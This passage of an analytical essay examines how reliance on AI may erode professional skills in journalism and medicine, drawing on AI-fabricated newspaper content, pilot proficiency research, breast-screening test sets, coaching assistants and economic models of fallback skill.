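After Buscaglia, several organisations could have made the same check. King Features, the syndicate that sold the supplement, said it had a strict policy against creating material with AI and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it. Bauder reports that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing his work. Victor Lim, a spokesman for the Sun-Times's owner, Chicago Public Media, admitted in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody at the paper had reviewed the supplement and that they had assumed King Features had an editorial process.

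The Philadelphia Inquirer had printed the supplement three days before the Sun-Times. Its article *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) confirms that the newsroom took no part in editing or producing the supplement, and quotes the editor calling the use of AI a serious breach of the paper's policies. Both the syndicate and one of its customers had banned this use of AI, but neither ban worked because nobody checked whether the writer had obeyed.

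Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* (2025) describes the apology by Melissa Bell, Chicago Public Media's chief executive. The circulation department had bought the supplement to save money, and she had quickly approved the deal. The company's AI policy was still a draft. The company responded by having a standards team and newsroom editors review all licensed material. Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list* adds that the newspaper promised to hold such material to the same editorial standards as its own. Having people review licensed material before it reaches readers should catch errors, but the newspaper did not present the review as a way to maintain anyone's skill.

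### The invented quotations

The Ars Technica case differs because the mistake came from a staff reporter who specialised in AI. In an editor's note quoted by 404 Media, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher confirmed that the story contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. A review of recent work had found no other cases.

Ars Technica already prohibited AI-generated material unless it was labelled and included for demonstration. Edwards believed he was following the rule because he and his co-author, Kyle Orland, had written the text themselves. The rule couldn't stop him from using AI-generated material because he didn't realise he was doing so.

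According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), Edwards acknowledged that he had not checked the quotations against the blog post, and Ars Technica fired him. He said that Orland had no part in the error. Having a second reporter on the byline therefore did not prevent the error, although Orland or an editor could have checked the quotations too.

Neither Buscaglia nor Edwards lacked the skill to do the missing check. The same seems true of the journalists in two other cases. A Wisconsin Watch editor told CJR that a journalist at the Wisconsin State Journal lost her job after a business, owner and quotation invented by AI appeared in her story. Arab News reported that the New York Times corrected an article by its Canada bureau chief that contained an AI-fabricated quotation. These cases support adding steps to catch errors, but they are not evidence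 of deskilling.

Deskilling would probably appear first in work that depends more on judgment, such as sensing that a document is wrong or noticing that three sources all rely on the same person. Failures in this work would also be harder to trace to AI, because there would be no invented book or quotation to point to.

### What journalists and writers report

In August 2026 the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* presented accounts from 20 media managers who were reshaping their workflows as human oversight came under growing pressure. The managers were describing their own organisations, so their accounts can't show whether reporters' skills have changed.

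Newsroom surveys have mostly covered AI adoption. CJR cites a 2025 survey by the Institute for Nonprofit News in which member newsrooms reported data analysis, data scraping and drafting grant applications among their most common uses of AI. It also cites a report by FT Strategies, a consultancy, in which 61% named skills gaps as a barrier to adopting AI. Those gaps are in the skills needed to use AI, so the figure doesn't measure how many journalists fear losing older skills.

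The most relevant survey covers writers more broadly. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 people who write for a living in various roles. They measured how far each person saw AI as a rival and how far as a collaborator, using separate scales because someone can both compete and cooperate with a tool. They looked at how each attitude related to productivity, job satisfaction and skill maintenance, which means continuing to practise a skill after mastering it.

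Writers who saw AI as a rival reported more skill maintenance, but when rivalry dominated, they also reported more strain and less satisfaction. Writers who saw AI mainly as a collaborator reported more productivity and satisfaction, but their answers on skill maintenance were consistent with long-term decline. Those who scored high on both rivalry and collaboration reported high productivity and skill maintenance, though they were less satisfied than those who mainly collaborated. Varanasi and colleagues conclude that designers should add friction to AI writing tools to encourage some rivalry.

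That conclusion goes well beyond the data. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it shows associations, not causes. A sense of rivalry may push writers to practise, but writers who already practise a lot may also be more inclined to see AI as a competitor. Varanasi and colleagues asked about practice partly because people may not notice their own skills fading, so they inferred "skill deterioration" from reported habits. The survey didn't test how well people wrote or checked things without AI, as an experiment on spotting misinformation after AI help did. The respondents were also writers, many of whom may never have to check whether a document is genuine.

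### Friction against the deadline

The failures make a good case for a small extra step, requiring reporters to match every quotation, name and title with its original before a story can run. They should do this even when they don't suspect a problem, since Edwards suspected nothing. An editor could ask for a link or timestamp beside each quotation and open a few of them. The matching would be a check-it-yourself step as long as the reporter did it, not an AI.

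A more ambitious version would borrow the AI-second workflow from the teaching hospitals. Before opening an AI summary of a long report, the journalist would read at least part of the report and write down what she thinks is new, what looks doubtful and whom she would call. She would then be practicing judgment that searching for a quotation does not require. No newsroom discussed here has adopted this workflow.

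Editors can reply that deadlines leave no time for this. A rival may publish first, and many newsrooms have fewer staff than before. Axios noted that the reading list appeared after the Sun-Times had cut its editorial staff by 20%. O'Reilly also argues that speed could help newsrooms cover more public meetings. Axios and others don't have enough reporters for city councils and school boards, and she hopes AI can transcribe and summarise those meetings so reporters can see what deserves a follow-up.

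The weakness of O'Reilly's AI-first plan is that nobody follows up on what the summary omits. But if no reporter would otherwise cover the meeting, requiring someone to watch all three hours first would lose more stories than it saved. Under her plan, reporters would still call people and investigate, so they would keep practising a large part of verification, but they would get less practice at deciding what matters in a long, dull meeting.

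The deadline argument fits the two failures less well. Buscaglia told the Inquirer he had put the supplement together in February, three months before it ran. Staff cuts had not removed a check on it either, since Lim said the paper had historically never reviewed these inserts. Edwards was hurrying, but the search he skipped was short, and he later said he should have taken a sick day. Deadlines are a better argument against having reporters work through whole documents unaided on every story. A newsroom could still ask for that on features and investigations, which have more time.

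### How newsrooms differ from clinics

Journalists often hear about their mistakes sooner than doctors do. A book blogger spotted the fake titles the day after the Sun-Times printed them, and Shambaugh knew he had never written the words attributed to him. A doctor may never learn that she missed a diagnosis if the patient goes elsewhere. But public correction works best when someone outside the newsroom knows the truth and has a reason to speak up. A misleading account of an obscure court filing can go uncorrected for years. Corrections also come after the damage is done, and they don't show whether the reporter could have caught the error alone.

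Supervision is closer in a teaching hospital, where a resident presents her cases to a senior doctor who can ask how she reached her diagnosis. An editor usually sees the finished copy and may ask about the sourcing, but has less reason to ask how the reporter would check a claim without AI. Freelancers may get even less attention, and the "Heat Index" supplement passed through two companies without anyone clearly taking charge of the editing. A newsroom is therefore less likely than a teaching hospital to notice that someone's judgment is weakening.

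Time pressure also differs between newsrooms and clinics. A news desk can hold a story or cut an unverified sentence, even if that means publishing late or saying less. An emergency doctor can't postpone treating a patient who is struggling to breathe, and doing nothing is also a decision. This makes a compulsory check easier to defend in a newsroom, despite its deadlines.

Regulation is much weaker in journalism than in medicine. Unlike doctors, American journalists don't need a licence or have to pass the supervised exams required to get one. The Society of Professional Journalists is revising its code of ethics for the first time in 12 years, largely because of AI, but Noveck (2026), in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, notes that the code is voluntary and unenforceable. Employers can punish a bad error, as Ars Technica did, but no outside body requires working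 reporters to show that they can still verify a story on their own.

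## Keeping skill without slowing live work: separate practice and assistants that coach

Airline captains, unlike journalists, must regularly show that they can still do their job. Many people who worry about AI and skill see aviation as a model for an alternative to the AI-second workflow. Under this approach, doctors and reporters would use AI freely on most of their live work and keep their skills up through test cases, simulations and a few cases done without AI. Others would keep the order of work the same but redesign the assistant to teach while it helps. Supporters of both ideas want to preserve unaided skill without requiring everyone to work through every case alone first.

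### How pilots stay in practice

American airline pilots keep up their manual flying partly by choice and partly because the law requires it. For the voluntary part, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises pilots to fly by hand periodically. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, a 2017 FAA safety alert, extends this advice to the whole departure and arrival when conditions permit. The captain decides each time, based on the weather, the traffic, the state of the aircraft and the crew's experience. The agency also advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

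The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this advice and warns that airlines may weaken their pilots' manual skills if they insist too much on automation. Neither document is binding, but the FAA's *§ 121.441 Proficiency checks* (2008) is. It requires a captain to have passed a proficiency check in the past 12 months and, in the past six months, either another check or an approved simulator course. LegalFix's *§ 121.441* shows that a 2019 revision kept both intervals.

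The voluntary part may have little effect. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that manual flight at three large airlines averaged less than five minutes per flight. In 2022, nearly five years after its alert, the FAA was still preparing a survey on whether airlines had adopted the advice.

### Which flying skills held up

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) is the study that Macnamara and colleagues cite to show that pilots' thinking skills fade more than their handling of the aircraft. It measured unaided performance by putting 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and taking away different parts of the automation.

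The pilots made few serious errors in steering the aircraft, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) turned off. They did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and only one got through the whole sequence without an error. Forgetting how to work the equipment doesn't explain these errors, because fifteen pilots could tune the beacon correctly.

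Casner and his colleagues also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings, without telling the pilots, and introduced three instrument faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
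| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many didn't check it. When the altimeter failed, the cockpit had another one that worked, and all five pilots who didn't look at it strayed from their altitude. This is very close to a failure of verification skill, because those pilots suspected a wrong reading and had the means to test it.

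The study was small, with sixteen volunteers. It had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can show which skills were weak but not how far they had declined. The pattern does fit a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Their handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly.

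Some of the results suggest that training days may not solve the problem. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but these seven did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and his colleagues suspect that the training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for new ones. The FAA similarly notes that many hand-flown exercises in its checks are so well known that they may not measure a pilot's real skill, and it advises airlines to add unexpected ones.

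Casner and his colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Pilots who closely follow what the automation is doing may therefore keep more of their skill without extra practice. But the researchers doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

### How far the analogy carries

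Diagnosis is more like navigating a plane than steering it. If doctors lose skills the way the pilots did, a doctor who still examines patients but lets an AI weigh the findings has handed over the skill that fades sooner, and she would need to practise it often.

KevinMD's *AI in medicine vs aviation* (2026) rejects the comparison between medicine and aviation because medicine's hardest problems are ambiguous and people may disagree about the goal. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) concede much of this in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a proposal by clinicians and aviation experts. They note that patients vary more than aircraft do and make their own choices, and that health care lacks aviation's well-funded central oversight. They add that an automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use it. An LLM can give a wrong answer as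 confidently as a right one, without any warning.

That last difference makes the aviation model harder to copy, because a doctor can't tell when to take over, but it also makes her own ability to check more valuable. The objection about ambiguity is strongest for decisions such as whether a frail patient should have surgery, where nobody can write an answer key. It is much weaker for reading scans, because the whole task is done on a screen and a biopsy or later scan usually shows which reading was correct.

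Fact-checking falls somewhere in between. A newsroom could build a test set from its own archive, with altered quotations, forged documents, photographs of known origin and official figures that turned out to be wrong. This would give reporters practice at tracing and comparing, but less at persuading a reluctant source to talk. They would also get less practice at noticing which sentence in a plausible story needs checking, because in a test they know that something may be wrong.

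The analogy with pilots is weakest for beginners, because all the pilots in Casner's study had already learned to fly by hand. The researchers warn that their findings may not hold if training changes. Occasional practice can maintain a skill, but it can't make up for never having learned it, a problem known as never-skilling.

### Breast-screening tests with known answers

Britain's breast-screening service already tests its staff in this way, using a set of test mammograms (breast X-rays) called PERFORMS. Every UK practitioner must take the test, according to Loughborough University, whose research underlies it. As Michalopoulou, Pugalenthi and colleagues (2023) describe in *A comparison of breast screening performance based on a standardised test*, each reader examines 60 difficult cases at her usual workstation and decides which women she would recall for further tests. Biopsies confirmed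 the cancers and benign growths, and the normal cases still had normal results three years later. Ten expert radiologists also gave an opinion on every case.

As soon as she finishes the set, the reader sees how each of her decisions compares with the pathology and the experts' view. Once everyone has taken the test, she also learns how she compares with her peers nationally. Feedback from live screening is much slower, because a cancer she missed may not be found until the woman's next appointment, three years later.

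The test can identify readers who need help. *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) found that 2.7% of participating readers in an international screening trial had extremely low cancer detection. Readers who do badly on the test also tend to do worse with real patients, but the link is weak, so it is hard to judge any one person from a middling score. Readers may also behave differently when no woman's care depends on their answer.

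There is less evidence that taking the test makes readers better. In October 2021 the organisers offered an optional set designed to reduce unnecessary recalls. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) compared 317 readers' results in the regular rounds before and after that set, and found that the readers' recall rate was significantly lower afterwards. But the readers had chosen to take the extra set, and the cases change from round to round, so the set may not explain the whole drop.

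Australia has a similar scheme called BREAST. *Radiologist Self-training* reports that a 60-case set takes about two hours and cites research in which regular annual practice raised diagnostic performance by up to 30%. Results were less encouraging in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, where radiologists read a training set with immediate feedback and then a second set. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, rose by 11.4%, but their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell by 18.5%. A combined measure of accuracy also fell slightly. Because the test set contained so many cancers, they may have learned to suspect cancer more readily without getting better at recognising it.

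The COVID-19 lockdown was a rare case in which live practice shrank but testing continued. British screening units paused routine work for about three months in 2020. Michalopoulou and colleagues found that readers of that year's PERFORMS test set caught 94.9% of the cancers, the highest figure in eight years, but correctly cleared only 78.9% of the breasts that needed no recall. The gap between the two figures was 16 percentage points, compared with 2 to 8 in the other years, and it narrowed again in 2021.

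Michalopoulou and colleagues attribute the change at least partly to the loss of live reading, though they acknowledge that some years' cases are harder than others. No AI was involved, and the readers did not become worse at spotting cancer. But if the explanation is right, an annual test without daily practice was not enough to keep their judgment steady about when to recall a woman.

### False threats in real baggage

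Airport security tests screeners during live work. A system called threat image projection occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener doesn't know which bags have one. If she flags the fake item, she sees a message that it was a test and examines the image again with the item removed. If she misses it, she sees a message identifying what she missed. Supervisors can add up the results and give more training to screeners who miss a lot.

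Each test takes only seconds, and screeners can't prepare for it as they could for an annual exam. The false threats also keep screeners looking for bombs, even though a screener may never see a real one in her career. Without them, she would face the same problem as radiologists, since people tend to miss what they're searching for more often when it is very rare.

The scores are hard to interpret. A screener who catches more of the inserted threats each month may be getting better at the job, or she may have learned to recognize the images. If her machine also marks suspicious objects automatically, her score measures her performance with its help. To measure unaided performance, the system would have to leave the inserted threats unmarked.

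A hospital could copy the scheme by adding old scans with known outcomes to a radiologist's queue, under invented names and without the AI's marks. It would need a reliable way to keep the invented patients out of its records and treatment lists. This is easier than planting errors in real patients' notes, which Raka and colleagues ruled out. An editor could likewise alter a quotation in a draft to see whether the reporter notices. But if the editor forgot to change it back, the newspaper would print a false quotation, and few editors would take that risk to test a skill.

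### Regular cases without AI

In August 2026, Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, proposed in the Guardian that trainees regularly handle cases without AI. According to 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on their article, they modelled this on the FAA's advice to pilots. They worry most about "never-skilling", arguing that a doctor who never learned to reason might not be able to learn it later, while one who has forgotten might relearn it.

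Bajaj and Sakran give the example of listing possible diagnoses. A trainee used to struggle to produce the list, leave something out, and learn from the omission and sometimes from the embarrassment. Now she can ask OpenEvidence and get a nearly perfect list. Bajaj and Sakran think that shame could be a useful restraint. In a case worked without AI, a trainee can again be wrong in front of somebody, which doesn't happen in a private test on a screen.

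Ong and colleagues would extend the practice to qualified doctors. They suggest a minimum amount of unaided work, the results of which would serve as a baseline for detecting decline. They would also add simulations in which the AI fails, and "surprise breaks" from AI where its use has become routine. Afterwards, the clinicians would discuss how they made their decisions.

They suggest "manual proficiency quotas", which is odd in a proposal inspired by aviation, because the FAA tells airlines to avoid quotas that have no scientific backing. Nobody has yet worked out how many unaided cases a doctor needs. Still, if a hospital lets busy doctors decide how much to practice, they may practice for only a few minutes at a time, as happens at airlines. A modest quota, adjusted as test results come in, seems better.

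The harder objection to AI-free days is that if the AI helps doctors find more disease, patients seen on those days get worse care for the sake of the doctor's future skill. Pilots reduce the equivalent risk by flying manually in good weather, but a doctor who works unaided only on easy cases won't practise the difficult judgments. A hospital could have the doctor record her decision first and the AI check it before anyone acts on it. That protects the patient, but for those cases it is the same as the AI-second workflow. Practising on stored cases avoids the problem because no patient's care depends on the doctor's answer.

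Robert Wachter told AAMCNews that designers could build AI tools that periodically test or coach their users as well as giving them answers. For instance, the program that helps a doctor all week might have her diagnose an old case on Friday. This would take minutes and put no patient at risk. It would also give her employer a record of her mistakes, so doctors would want to know who could see the scores before agreeing to it.

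### Assistants that hint and ask

Wachter's word "coach" suggests a different remedy, changing how the assistant helps. In *The real test of an AI tutor*, Sullivan (2026) argues that a good AI tutor makes clinicians think before they check, and that it should be judged by what learners can do without it.

In the simplest design, the assistant gives a hint before an answer. When the resident types in the history of the young man whose asthma treatment failed, it might point out only that a month of treatment has changed nothing. She still has to realise that he may not have asthma, and she can ask for more if she is stuck. In another design, the assistant asks questions but offers no conclusion. If a reporter were checking the councillor's claim about burglaries, it might ask which two years the councillor was comparing.

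As with most frictional AI, the assistant has already chosen what to look at, so the resident practises explaining the important fact but not finding it. A hint can also mislead her if the AI has misread the case. A tired resident can open an ordinary chatbot in another window, so hints will work best for people who want to learn or whose supervisors control the tools.

The most detailed coaching design comes from software engineering, where AI agents now write much of the code. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, built a prototype called SHIELD that runs beside a programmer's AI agent. It works in stages:

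1. The coding agent reports each change it makes, with its reasons, the alternatives it considered and its confidence.
2. SHIELD compares the ideas involved with a map of what the programmer already seems to know. It drops anything trivial or familiar.
3. If it finds a likely gap, it puts a question in a queue, which she can answer in her own words whenever she likes.
4. If her answer shows that she doesn't understand, it writes a short lesson about that particular change. A follow-up question then checks whether she has learned it, and SHIELD updates its map.

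In one example, the agent fixes a program that resends failed payment messages at fixed intervals. The new code waits longer after each failure and randomly varies the delay. SHIELD prompts the programmer to explain the idea behind the change.

Mehra and colleagues made the questions optional because they don't want to interrupt the work, and rare because people ignore a system that asks too often. Those choices reduce disruption but also limit what SHIELD can do. The programmer reads the question after the agent has changed the code, so SHIELD is meant to teach her to understand solutions, not to stop bad changes. She may still be unable to produce a solution herself. SHIELD also relies on the agent's account of its own reasoning, and Ong and colleagues warn that an LLM's justifications may not reflect valid reasoning. Mehra and colleagues plan user studies but have not yet measured whether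 programmers learn from SHIELD.

### Feedback on reliance, and prompts where the risk is high

An assistant can also show people how they use it. A monthly summary might show a radiologist that she accepted 97% of the AI's findings and spent four seconds on each. Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor how often clinicians agree with the AI, to detect overreliance. Agreement alone is a poor measure, because a careful doctor should nearly always agree with an AI that is nearly always right. The useful figure is how often the doctor accepts the AI's wrong answers, which the hospital can measure only on cases with known answers. Researchers have also run a trial of metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to reflect on their own thinking.

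People may resist this kind of monitoring if managers can see it. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists for a year as they began using an AI that drafts radiation treatment plans. One specialist admitted, "I approve too quickly." The researchers added a display beside the AI's prediction that showed which colleagues had changed a plan, when and why. Only clinicians could see these records, they could hide their names, and the hospital kept the records separate from its performance measures. The researchers also propose early-warning signals for fading expertise and routines for recovering it. The specialists' remarks don't measure skill, but the privacy rules are worth copying because doctors who expect punishment have a reason to hide how much they rely on the AI.

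In the last design, the assistant interrupts only in risky cases, as Zhai proposes for clinical work. It would let a routine prescription through but stop the doctor before an unusual dose. Doctors are more likely to tolerate interruptions when there are fewer of them. A gentler version marks each answer with a traffic-light colour to show how much checking it needs, and researchers have tested such cues in a trial.

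Someone or something still has to identify the risky cases. The young man's failed asthma treatment looks routine until somebody questions the diagnosis, and Benj Edwards did not know that his quotations were false. If the assistant prompts the user only when its own confidence is low, it won't do so when it is confidently wrong. A designer can avoid some of this by tying prompts to the type of task, so that every direct quotation or change of diagnosis triggers one, regardless of the AI's confidence.

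## The case for letting some skills go

Separate practice, coaching assistants and the AI-second workflow all take time or money, and their supporters assume the skill is worth the effort and expense. Robert Wachter, who would like AI tools to test doctors from time to time, doesn't believe that about every skill. "I no longer know how to read a map, and that's fine," he told AAMCNews. On this view, doctors and reporters have to weigh practice against other uses of their time, and some skills won't be worth practicing.

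### A skill that surgeons stopped needing

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and now an executive at the MetroHealth System, gave a medical example at the conference where Eric Poon asked which skills clinicians need to retain. Tanner reports that Chehade used to worry about younger colleagues trained in robotic surgery and in laparoscopic surgery, which uses a camera and small cuts. He feared they wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

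This is a better example than the map because the stakes were high and experienced people had worried about the loss. But it is one surgeon's recollection, without complication rates. Surgeons also still have to open the abdomen when they meet one of the remaining complications. Chehade said that such solutions come only if people work towards them.

Wachter defended AI in general by arguing that American health care already fails its patients, but his argument also counts against friction. Like AI-free days, friction may give patients worse diagnoses so that doctors can maintain their skills. In Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the chief executive of a medical AI start-up says it borders on "malpractice" that doctors aren't already using the best models for second opinions. That executive has a commercial interest, and doctors who use AI for a second opinion can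 still make their own diagnosis first.

### When the clinician lowers the score

A human step may also make the result worse when the AI is available. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, tested this on data from two earlier studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma. The data included the AI's predictions and clinicians' judgments of the same cases with and without AI support, so they could compare the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together. They argue that a hospital should keep the combination only if it beats both alternatives.

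Each judgment was a probability, p, that the patient had the disease. Its score was 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not. A radiologist who gave a probability of 80% scored 0.96 if the disease was present and 0.36 if it was absent.

| Setting | Reads | Assisted clinician compared with clinician alone | Assisted clinician compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
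| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.0056 | −0.0175 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 | −0.0143 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no patient history | 875 | +0.0185 | −0.0246 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.0106 | −0.0157 |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.0836 | −0.0206 |
| Melanoma, AI support with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 | −0.0328 |

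Across 8,723 reads, assisted clinicians did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone in all six settings. Their gains over unassisted clinicians were statistically clear in four settings, but the gains in the two X-ray settings with patient history could be due to chance. They fell short of the AI by roughly two to three standard errors. A hospital that compared only assisted and unassisted doctors would conclude that the combination worked, without learning that the AI scored higher on its own.

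*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a radiology experiment that suggests a reason. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and combined them badly with their own information. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which human-AI combinations often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when that was the AI.

The six-setting results measure performance during the study, with and without the AI, so they don't show whether anyone's skill later rose or fell. They come from reader studies, not from hospitals using the AI on live cases, and some clinicians saw the same case more than once. Correct answers also score higher when given with more confidence, so a doctor who gives a 70% probability to a disease that is present scores lower than an AI that gives 95%, even if both would order the same treatment.

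Adding a human also doesn't always worsen the AI's performance. Khosravi and Huo contrast the clinical results with a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, where the AI alone passed 0.67% of tasks, the human alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

The gap between doctor and AI is much wider in Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. Microsoft AI, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), announced the results on 22 October, the day *Science* published the study. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, had described the design in an earlier version. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations:

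1. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient.
2. She, or it, asks questions and orders specific tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file but reveals only what someone asks for. If the published case lacks a test, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" had been a clue that the test was a wrong turn.
3. Once the doctor or the AI commits to a diagnosis, another language model, the Judge, compares it with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.
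4. The program adds up the estimated price of the tests, plus $300 for each visit.

MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and the second chooses tests to tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

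A doctor who reviewed MAI-DxO's answers to 100 of the complex cases would have about 17 errors to catch and 83 correct answers that she could wrongly change. If she replaced its answer with her own every time they disagreed, she would score the same as if she had worked alone.

But Microsoft tested the AI and the physicians separately, so the study doesn't show how well a doctor would check the AI's work. The physicians also worked alone, whereas a hospital doctor can call a specialist. And because the cases were simulated, the study can't show whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

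With real patients' records, the AI's lead was smaller. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study* describes a study of a preview version of OpenAI's o1, published in *Science* in April 2026. Semafor reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The AI worked only from written notes that clinicians had produced by examining and questioning the patients.

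### What fallback skill is worth to an employer

An employer whose AI outperforms its staff may still want them to keep practicing for when the AI fails. Singh and colleagues built an economic model of that choice with two periods, now and later.

A worker's skill, s, is the share of a standard workload that she completes correctly without AI. The AI's capability, α, is the share that it completes correctly when it works, and π is the probability that it fails and she has to do the job alone. The firm chooses her engagement, h, from 0, where the work is left to the AI, to 1, where she is fully involved. Singh and colleagues' ways to raise engagement include AI-free settings and rules that make people commit to a judgment first, so h covers many check-it-yourself steps.

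When the AI works, output is α + δh(s − α), where δ measures how much the worker's involvement changes the result. When it fails, output is s. Singh and colleagues study workers who are less skilled than the AI, so engagement always lowers output today. In return, it changes the worker's skill in the next period:

s₂ = s₁ + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s₁)

Here φ is the rate at which the worker learns and γ is the rate at which her skill erodes. Without engagement, she gets worse. She learns most from an AI that works only some of the time, because she needs both good output to learn from and chances to do the job herself.

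Her skill stays level when her engagement, h, equals γ/(φπ + γ). With illustrative values from Singh and colleagues (φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3), her engagement must be 0.63 if the AI fails 35% of the time and 0.92 if it fails 5% of the time. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs the worker's skill less often but has to involve her more to preserve it.

If workers can't change jobs, the firm values their skill only as a fallback. An extra unit of skill in the second period earns revenue in proportion to the AI's failure rate, π, so halving π halves that revenue. A more capable AI that fails equally often doesn't change the value of fallback skill, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI is off. The firm aims for a target level of skill and puts most of its effort into the weakest workers, who are the cheapest to bring up to that level. In the last period, it leaves the work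 to the AI because there is no later period to prepare for.

Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm that pays the same wages. Workers now choose between the firms partly by how much skill each job will give them, so engaging workers helps a firm recruit. This pushes firms towards engaging their more skilled workers, who give up less output when they take part and gain more in future wages. A more capable AI now increases engagement because workers have more to learn from it, while a more reliable AI can increase or reduce engagement.

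But workers can also take their skill to the other firm. If workers respond only weakly to what a job teaches, both firms tend to invest less in training than a firm whose workers can't leave. In one numerical example, a firm that doesn't train its workers at all earns more per worker than a rival that trains them fully (7.732 against 7.465). A hospital that relies on hiring radiologists trained elsewhere is in a similar position to the firm that doesn't train. Individual employers may therefore provide too little practice, which is a reason for professional bodies to require it.

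The model partly supports letting skills go, since an employer has less reason to pay for a fallback it seldom uses. But some of its assumptions fit verification skill badly. It assumes that engagement moves the output towards the worker's own level, so a worker who is less accurate than the AI overall can never improve the result by catching its particular mistakes. It also assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill without practice, which rules out deskilling among the best experts. Finally, the firm loses only output when a failure occurs, with no extra penalty for a patient's death or a ruined reputation.

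### Where the map comparison breaks down

Wachter himself says doctors need to stay sharp because AI tools aren't always available. A driver whose phone dies can stop and ask for directions, but an emergency doctor whose system goes down may have only minutes to treat a patient. A hospital could buy a second AI from another supplier, but it would still need somebody on each shift who can work without AI, because the second system would also be useless in a power cut.

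People who want to preserve skill also argue that AI makes more mistakes in unusual cases, where a human check matters most. AAMCNews reports that OpenEvidence scored 100% on the American medical licensing exam but, in a pilot study published in December 2025, answered only about a third of questions on complex and subspecialty cases correctly. MAI-DxO weakens this objection because it did far better than physicians on very hard cases, but experts had already worked out and written up those cases. In a clinic, the case history may be wrong, as it was for the young man whose record said he had asthma.

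The value of a human check depends on how often the doctor is right when the AI is wrong, which the overall scores for MAI-DxO don't measure. The 36% of cases that physicians got right could include most of the cases that the AI got wrong, or almost none of them.

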